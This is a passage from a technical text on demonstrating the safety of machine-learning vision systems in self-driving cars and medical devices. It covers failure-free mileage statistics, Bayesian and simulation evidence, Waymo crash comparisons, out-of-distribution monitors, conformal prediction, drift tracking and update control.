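With $c = 0.001$ and $m = 0.049$, the detector misses 5% of all frames. If stronger regularisation halves $m$, the share of missed frames falls to about 2.5%, a clear gain on a benchmark. The second term shrinks by a factor of about 1,000, but it was already negligible, so the detector still misses 1 sign in 1,000. To lower that figure, the developer has to reduce $c$, for example by training on realistic images of signs against low sun.

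For the same reason, the trials in the rule of three have to be approaches to signs, not frames. Showing that the detector misses fewer than 1 sign in 1,000 takes 3,000 approaches without a complete miss.

Even on separate approaches to signs, detection failures may share a cause, such as fog. Suppose a car passes 3,000 signs in ten days, and dense fog occurs on one day in 100. If each day's weather is independent of the others, there is a 90% chance that the test includes no dense fog. The 3,000 approaches would then provide no evidence about how the detector performs in dense fog.

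### New conditions and retrained models

The rule also assumes that test conditions match future ones. Soon after RAND published Kalra and Paddock's figures, Peter Bishop pointed out on a mailing list for safety engineers that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* that those miles must cover the same range and frequency of conditions as the human driving used for comparison.

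Suppose a car has a failure rate of $r$ per mile on clear roads and $100r$ in snow. A record from a city without snow shows only the first rate. If the car moves to a city where 5% of its miles are in snow, the average rate becomes

$$0.95r + 0.05\times 100r = 5.95r.$$

More driving in the first city would not reveal this increase. In an open environment, the developer may not know which condition is missing from the record.

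The other assumption is that the model stays the same. Kalra and Paddock note that developers are likely to improve their cars during a test that lasts for years, so proving safety may take even more miles. Ashmore and colleagues place the choice of settings that control overfitting in the learning stage, before verification. A developer who retrains with a different penalty strength therefore has a new model to verify, even if its validation accuracy is the same.

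The old record can still count for something, but only with an argument for why it applies to the new model. Suppose the old model causes one death per 100 million miles, and the developer sees a 1% chance that retraining has introduced a fault that causes one death per million miles. The possible fault adds

$$0.01 \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-8}$$

deaths per mile, which doubles the expected rate. After 3 million miles without a death, the chance that the new model has this fault falls to about 0.05%. The developer would not have to repeat the whole 300 million miles, provided there is good reason to believe that the models are otherwise equally safe. A fault that causes a death only once in 30 million miles would take 30 times as long to rule out to the same degree.

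Even the largest fleets accumulate miles slowly by this standard. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page gives 271.3 million by June 2026, an increase of roughly 100 million miles in six months. At that pace, the fleet would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles on a single software version.

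### Using evidence from before the test

One reply to these calculations is that developers start with some evidence. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Littlewood and colleagues published in 2011, combines that earlier evidence with a failure-free record, without requiring the developer to specify a probability for every possible failure rate.

Suppose the earlier evidence justifies a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than some low value $\varepsilon$. The method assumes the least favourable case that fits this belief. The rate is exactly $\varepsilon$ with probability $\theta$, and otherwise it is just above the limit $p$. After $n$ trials without failure, the probability that the system meets the limit is then at least

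$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

Suppose the limit is one death per 100 million miles and $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of that. If the developer is already 90% sure that the rate is no higher than $\varepsilon$, 83 million miles without a death raise the probability of meeting the limit to 95%. If the developer is only 50% sure, reaching 95% takes 327 million miles without a death, slightly more than under the rule of three. But the Bayesian result is stronger because it gives a probability that the system meets the limit.

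The reduction in test driving depends entirely on $\theta$. A developer who was 95% sure at the outset would not need to drive at all. Good validation results on data from the training distribution cannot justify 90% confidence in a rate of one death per billion miles in operation. The developer would need other evidence, such as a long record from a very similar system in similar conditions, and would have to explain why that evidence applies to the new system.

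### Making rare events common in simulation

Simulation can produce dangerous situations much more often than ordinary driving does. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each simulated event by $P/Q$, where $P$ is the event's probability in real driving and $Q$ is its probability in the simulation.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in 1 of 100,000 encounters, and the system under test crashes in 1% of these cases. The true crash probability is then 1 in 10 million per encounter. Ordinary simulation would need about a billion encounters to produce 100 crashes. A simulator that makes the other car cut in half the time needs only 20,000. Each crash has a weight of $0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002$, so the estimate is

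$$\frac{100\times 0.00002}{20{,}000} = 10^{-7},$$

which is the correct rate.

This saves a lot of computation, but the developer has to know how often such events occur in real traffic. If dangerous cut-ins are five times as common as the developer assumes, the true failure rate is five times the estimate. The estimate also leaves out any event that the simulator cannot produce.

Simulation can quickly show that a system is unsafe. *TeraSim* (2025) reports about 6,000 simulated episodes with Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimates its crash rate at 4.16 per 1,000 miles. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same system in simulation and on a physical track. They report 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate, and found several previously unknown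 unsafe situations.

Using simulation to show that a system is safe is much harder. In the TeraSim experiment, the driving software received the true positions of surrounding objects instead of camera images. The estimate therefore leaves out errors in recognising objects, the errors that regularising a vision model might reduce.

Waymo cites another kind of simulation as evidence about deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced a human driver with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the simulations included only crashes that human drivers had, so they cannot show how often the software would cause a crash that a human driver would easily avoid.

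### Redundant channels

A car can also use two detectors, such as one with a camera and one with radar, and brake if either reports an obstacle. If each misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both miss only 1 obstacle in 100 million. Showing that each detector meets its rate would take 30,000 failure-free trials per detector, while showing the combined rate by testing the pair directly would take 300 million.

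The shortcut fails if the detectors share even a few causes of failure. If 5% of each detector's misses come from a condition that makes both fail, they miss the same obstacle about once in 200,000 cases, 500 times as often as if their misses were independent.

Failures can overlap even when people work separately. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot establish independence at very low failure rates, because that would take as much testing as measuring the combined system's failure rate.

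Developers can still make shared failures less likely by using sensors that work on different physical principles, such as a camera and a radar. Fog that hides an obstacle from the camera affects the radar much less, though both detectors may still fail on an unusual object missing from their training sets. Two networks trained on the same images with different penalties have the same gaps in their data, so there is little reason to expect them to fail independently.

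### What large fleets have shown

Driverless fleets have now driven far enough for their injury rates to be compared with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's cars with human-driven vehicles of the same type, in the same areas and on the same types of road.

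Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, a suspected serious injury or an airbag deployment. The largest total reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where crashes that caused an injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars.

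A newer Waymo study, which had passed peer review by July 2026, covers 127 million miles and also compares Waymo's cars with human drivers at the same time of day and day of the week. Timing matters because crash rates are higher overnight, and Waymo's cars do about four times as large a share of their driving then as the average human driver. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reports that Waymo's cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had at the same places and times, but gives no confidence interval for this figure.

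Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide a more independent check in *Rise of the machines*. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, but they too relied on Waymo for its mileage. Human drivers often do not report minor crashes, so the researchers read descriptions of the driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

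According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. If the only uncertainty is chance variation in those 64 crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 59% to 75%. The rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

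Waymo's cars often drive without passengers, so fewer people are at risk in a crash, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that this can lower the injury rate. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down by 82%, the same reduction as for injury crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers.

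This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on surface streets in the cities studied. The evidence does not yet extend to several other claims:

- **Deaths.** Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure assumes no deaths and an unchanged system.
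- **Other conditions.** The main comparisons exclude freeways, and the cities have no appreciable snowfall.
- **A particular software release.** Most of Waymo's figures combine all the versions it has used. It assesses each new release separately, before deployment.
- **Other companies.** Teoh and colleagues limit their results to the vehicles they studied, and IIHS points out that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

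The records also cover the whole system, including its sensors, maps and remote human assistance, so they cannot show how much any form of regularisation contributed.

Failures in rare situations have to be counted separately. If a fleet encounters a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles, its 271.3 million miles would include about 27,000 encounters. Even if the cars had handled every one correctly, with the same software throughout, the rule of three would show only that they fail in fewer than about 1 in 9,000 such encounters.

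## Monitoring and fallback during operation

Developers can learn little from a good safety record about how a system will handle an object or a kind of weather that the fleet has never encountered. A run-time monitor is meant to help with such inputs. It checks the system's inputs or outputs during operation and triggers a fallback, such as slowing down or calling a human, when they look unsafe or unfamiliar. The model then does not have to be right about every input, as long as the monitor detects the problem while a safe response is still possible.

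Monitors check for different things. In a system that finds the runway in a landing aircraft's camera image, one monitor might check that visibility is within the ODD, a second might flag images unlike the training data, and a third might check for signs of a mistake, such as a runway outline that jumps between frames. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) treats these as complementary, because a model can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. For the same reason, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it discards. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs very well can give a false impression of safety.

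### Three scores for unfamiliar inputs

Many learned monitors give each input a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the model's confidence in its top class. In the horse example, the class scores 4, 1 and 0 gave the same confidence as −6, −9 and −10. The energy score uses their overall level instead:

$$S(x)=\log\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}.$$

It is 4.1 in the first case and −5.9 in the second, so a threshold of zero would flag only the second image.

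A distance score compares the network's internal features $\phi(x)$ with those of the training data. If $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within classes, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

$$d(x)=\min_c\,\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

The score measures each deviation relative to the feature's normal variation. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score for the first feature and 25 for the second.

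Reconstruction error comes from a separate network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The score is $\|x-D(E(x))\|^2$, where $E$ compresses the image $x$ and $D$ rebuilds it. Images unlike the training data should have larger errors, but a plain, smooth image can be easy to rebuild even when its content is unfamiliar. Models that estimate an image's probability are also unreliable. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that models that fit the training images better were not consistently better at detecting unfamiliar ones.

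### Near and far from the training data

To compare scores, researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. They call this share the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR@95) because they treat "familiar" as the positive class. For a safety engineer, these false positives are missed detections, and the 5% of familiar inputs that don't pass are false alarms.

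*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 scores on a strong image network trained to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives the lowest miss rate any score achieved on each set of unfamiliar images.

| Unfamiliar images | Missed |
|---|---|
| Plants from a nature collection | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O, varied photographs | 5.8% |
| NINCO, screened to remove known classes | 16.9% |
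| ImageNet-OOD, also screened | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k, objects mistaken for known classes | 65.0% |

The last set consists of 655 pictures that were mislabelled in ImageNet. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. Objects that people have already confused with a known class are a hard test, but they resemble the dangerous cases on a road, such as an unusual vehicle that looks almost like an ordinary one. Even these miss rates are optimistic, because they use the best score for each set, which a developer could not pick without examples of the unfamiliar objects.

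Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images to text, giving them names of objects outside the known classes. The best model still missed 51% of the last set when a language model had generated the names, but only 6% when it was given the correct names of the unfamiliar objects. The model could therefore tell these objects apart only if someone knew in advance which ones to expect.

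Other recent tests also show a gap between near and far inputs. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, missed 60.1% of CIFAR-10 images but only 0.01% of handwritten digits. *RankOOD* (2025) reports a smaller gap on a CIFAR-10 classifier, where plain confidence missed 48% of near inputs and 32% of far ones. Near inputs may be particularly hard to detect with specialised models. In *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), nine scores missed between 31% and 79% of unfamiliar classes from the model's own domain, across five domains including colon images, satellite images and food.

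### Blind spots that the monitor shares with the model

A monitor that calculates its score from the model's own features $\phi$ cannot distinguish two inputs with the same features, because $\phi(x)=\phi(x')$ gives both the same score. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. The Mahalanobis score ranked a dog as less familiar than a known object only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

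Larger networks learn more features, but this reduces the problem only slowly. To find the best result that any linear score could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a developer could not do in practice. Even with the features of the largest network they tested, this classifier ranked more than 5% of pairs wrongly on ImageNet-OOD.

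Regularisation can make a monitor miss more changes in operating conditions. If a developer varies the brightness of the training images, the network may learn to extract the same features from bright and dim scenes. This helps it recognise pedestrians at dusk, but a monitor that relies on those features may then fail to detect that the light is fading. Li and colleagues argue that using a model's predictions to detect such changes conflicts with designing the model to be insensitive to them.

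Outlier exposure, a form of regularisation meant to improve detection, has a similar drawback. The developer adds unrelated images to the training data and penalises confident predictions on them. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, this improved detection on most tests with new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes whose appearance had changed.

Some monitors check for errors more directly. In *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Corbière, 2022), a second network learns to predict the probability that the first assigns to the correct class. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features the model needs to make it are missing, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident. Both methods are meant to catch errors that a confidence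 score alone would miss, but they still depend on training data or on the model's own features.

### Why detection is not learnable in general

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that a better score cannot remove the difficulty altogether. It considers an algorithm that receives only familiar examples. A situation consists of a familiar distribution, an unfamiliar distribution and the share $\alpha$ of inputs that are unfamiliar. Detection is learnable over a collection of situations if the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error in every one of them as the number of examples grows.

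For a monitor $h$, let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ be the error rate on familiar inputs and $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ the error rate on unfamiliar ones. If $\alpha$ can take any value, detection is learnable only if

$$\inf_h\big[(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha R_{\text{out}}(h)\big]=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

The symbol $\inf$ means the lowest achievable value. In words, the best monitor for the mixture must do as well on each part as a monitor designed for that part alone.

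This fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose that 20% of familiar inputs and 60% of unfamiliar ones are indistinguishable dark shapes, and that all other inputs are easy to tell apart. The right-hand side is zero, because a monitor that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar inputs and one that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs. If a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs is unfamiliar, accepting the dark shapes gives an error rate of $0.6\alpha$, and rejecting them gives $0.2(1-\alpha)$. Accepting is better if 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and rejecting is better if half are. The algorithm can't learn which case applies because it has no unfamiliar examples.

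Fang and colleagues show that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and new inputs don't overlap. A finite training set leaves gaps, and an input that falls in one may be either new or a familiar kind that happens to be missing from the sample. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove the same result without restricting the type of monitor.

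They also identify conditions that make detection possible. If every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every possible familiar one, the monitor can accept whatever lies within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data fill the familiar region. But if familiar inputs consist of ten numbers that vary freely between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a change of 0.1 in any of them, covering the region takes at least $5^{10}$ examples, almost ten million. Real images vary much less freely, which may explain why detection often works better than the theory suggests.

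Fang and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar images is learnable when they clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. This is consistent with the low miss rates for distant inputs in recent tests. In their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they prove similar limits for scores that only rank inputs and advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

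### Conformal prediction

A monitor can also act on a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. Conformal prediction builds such sets from any classifier, with a stated coverage rate, meaning how often the set contains the correct answer. The usual version works as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled calibration examples that played no part in training.
2. Give each a score $s(x_i,y_i)=1-p_{y_i}(x_i)$, which is high when the model gave the correct class a low probability.
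3. For a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$.
4. For a new input, return every class whose score is no higher than $\hat q$.

The result is the set

$$C(x)=\{y : s(x,y)\le\hat q\},\qquad \Pr\big[y\in C(x)\big]\ge 1-\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the permitted share of misses. With 999 calibration examples and a target coverage of 90%, $\hat q$ is the 900th lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 30%. An object that is 50% likely to be a car, 35% a pedestrian and 15% a bicycle gives the set {car, pedestrian}, so the vehicle can prepare to brake.

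The guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, provided that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 900. If the new input comes from a different distribution, the prediction sets can miss their coverage target (*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, 2025).

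*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that the coverage guarantee can fail even when only the mix of familiar conditions changes. Suppose that coverage is 95% in clear weather and 45% in fog. If 10% of the calibration images show fog, average coverage is 90%. If 60% of the images in operation show fog, coverage drops to 65%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports violations of the guarantee when the class mix changes, and recommends recalibrating with new representative data from each site. An object from an unknown class is never covered, because its correct label is not among those the model can predict.

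The size of the loss in coverage is hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examined eight tasks on supply-chain records, such as predicting payment terms. The calibration data came from February to July 2020 and the test data from later in the COVID-19 pandemic. The target coverage was 90%, and coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard tests detected distribution shift on all eight tasks, so they could not show which models would fail. A monitor for a safety-critical system could have the same problem, although these records are unrelated to safety.

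An adaptive version changes the permitted miss rate after each prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. Lee found that this restored coverage under severe shift, but at a substantial cost in how informative the sets were. It also requires the correct answer soon after each prediction, which a moving car rarely gets.

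### Checks that do not use the model

Other checks rely on separate information, so they need not share the model's blind spots:

- **Sensor health.** Software can detect missing frames, late timestamps or a camera image that does not change while the wheels turn.
- **Map agreement.** If the map shows a stop sign at a junction and the detector reports none, the car can slow down. The map may be out of date, so a mismatch shows only that one of the two is wrong.
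- **Physical plausibility.** A pedestrian who appears to move 10 metres between frames a thirtieth of a second apart would be travelling at 300 metres per second. An aircraft on a standard three-degree approach should be about 105 metres up when it is 2 kilometres from touchdown, so an altimeter can expose a misplaced runway.

Dario and colleagues note that such checks are difficult for complex vision tasks, because often only another neural network can provide the same information. For example, a system can check an estimated position against an altimeter reading, but it cannot use an altimeter to recognise an animal on the runway.

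The benefit of an independent check is easier to estimate. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a component meant only for German roads. If half of all uses outside its intended scope happen abroad, and a location check detects 99% of the uses abroad, the check catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses. According to the paper, however, there is no reasonable way to justify an absolute detection rate for a learned detector of unfamiliar inputs, because nobody has a representative sample of such inputs. Developers can measure only the detector's false-alarm rate and how it compares with other detectors.

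Monitors that check written rules also miss failures the rules don't cover. The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) checks whether a perception system's outputs satisfy rules about properties such as confidence and consistency. In the paper's own tests, it detected 93.5% of failures that the system had not reported, with no false alarms. The paper attributes a missed failure to a gap in the specification rather than to the monitor, but the risk to passengers is the same either way.

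### A worked example of false alarms

Suppose a car encounters one million traffic scenes, of which 100 contain an unfamiliar object. Its monitor raises a false alarm in 5% of familiar scenes. The table uses two miss rates from Rozumnyi and colleagues, 16.9% for NINCO and 65% for Fi-ImageNet-1k. It is also based on three assumptions: 1 in 10 unfamiliar objects would cause a crash without an alarm, every correct alarm prevents the crash, and 1 in 10,000 false alarms causes a crash, for example when the car brakes and another hits it from behind.

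| Per million scenes | Less similar objects | Very similar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar objects detected | 83 | 35 |
| False alarms | 49,995 | 49,995 |
| Crashes prevented | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| Crashes caused | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The monitor prevents more crashes than it causes in the first case, but makes the car less safe in the second. Even in the first case, only about 1 alarm in 600 is correct, so a human supervisor would soon learn to ignore the alarms. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) states the aim as raising safety without reducing availability.

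A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would also miss more unfamiliar objects. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 1,000 false alarms would cause 0.1 crashes. The car could also slow only slightly at the first alarm and brake hard when an independent check confirms it, so that each false alarm does less harm.

### A fallback that is safe and fast enough

Developers can also suppress brief false alarms by waiting until several frames agree, but this delays the response. Suppose a car detects an obstacle 80 metres ahead and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At 50 kilometres per hour it needs 16 metres to stop, which leaves 4.6 seconds for the monitor to react. At 110 kilometres per hour it needs 78 metres, which leaves 0.07 seconds, or about two frames. A monitor that waits for ten frames would therefore react too late at motorway speed, even though it is fast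 enough in town.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends specifying, for each monitored condition, the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. For fog, the assumption might be that visibility exceeds 150 metres. The car could measure visibility ten times a second. If visibility fell below 150 metres, the car could have one second to start slowing to a speed at which it can stop within the visible distance. Some of the Tesla system's warnings of poor visibility came too late for such a response.

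The fallback also has to be safe where the car uses it. Stopping may be reasonable in a quiet street but dangerous in a tunnel or on a level crossing. An aircraft on approach cannot stop, so its landing system has to alert the pilot while there is still enough height to abort. If fog has blinded a car's cameras, the car cannot rely on them to steer onto the hard shoulder. Nor should it rely on a remote operator alone, because *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires local protection to remain available when remote services fail.

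### Tracking drift after release

A monitor for single inputs can miss a slow decline that makes no individual input look unusual. One standard remedy is to accumulate small excesses over time. Suppose a hospital checks 500 of a model's predictions each week and normally finds 50 errors. With $e_t$ for the number of errors in week $t$, it can track

$$S_t=\max\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-55\big)$$

and investigate when $S_t$ exceeds 22. If the error rate rises from 10% to 12%, this takes about five weeks on average. If nothing changes, a false alarm occurs roughly once a decade.

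The method requires correct answers, which a hospital may learn within days. But nobody labels most of the frames that a fleet of cars records, so developers have to use indirect signs, such as more frequent human interventions or repeated changes of plan. They can also test whether incoming data differ from the training data, although in Lee's experiment such tests could not distinguish harmless shifts from damaging ones.

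Incident reports add cases that the developer's own measures miss. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and advanced driver assistance. The Tesla investigation suggests that gaps in the underlying data leave such reports incomplete.

Developers who set the triggers for withdrawal before release are less tempted to explain failures away. For example, if the safety case allows one serious incident per million miles and the true rate is at that limit, the chance of three or more in the first 100,000 miles is about 1 in 6,500, so three would be a strong reason to suspend operation. This calculation assumes that incidents are independent, which they may not be when one fault affects every car in a fleet. In that case, a single event may justify restricting the ODD, as Waymo did for flooded roads, until the developer understands the cause.

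### Controlled updates

An update can introduce new failures, as the software release behind Waymo's school bus recall did. Developers can first run the new version in the background, where it receives live data but controls nothing. If the old and new versions disagree on 2,000 of a million frames, reviewers can concentrate on those 2,000, although this will not reveal errors that both versions make. Developers can then release the update to a few vehicles and keep the old version ready to restore if necessary.

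ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on measures during operation, under which developers collect field data after release and re-evaluate the assurance argument. ISO (2024) published the first edition in December 2024 and has since marked it for revision, so its requirements may change.

Since December 2022, section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed medical-device manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled software, from December 2024, recommends that the plan include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission if it follows the protocol.

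For example, a plan could allow a manufacturer to retrain a sepsis model when a hospital buys a new blood analyser. It could specify how many patients' data the manufacturer must collect, which test results the new model must achieve for each patient group, and when to restore the old version. The manufacturer might adjust the regularisation strength during retraining if the plan permits it, but the new model would still have to pass the same tests. A change outside the plan, such as using the model for children when the authorisation covers only adults, would generally require a new submission.
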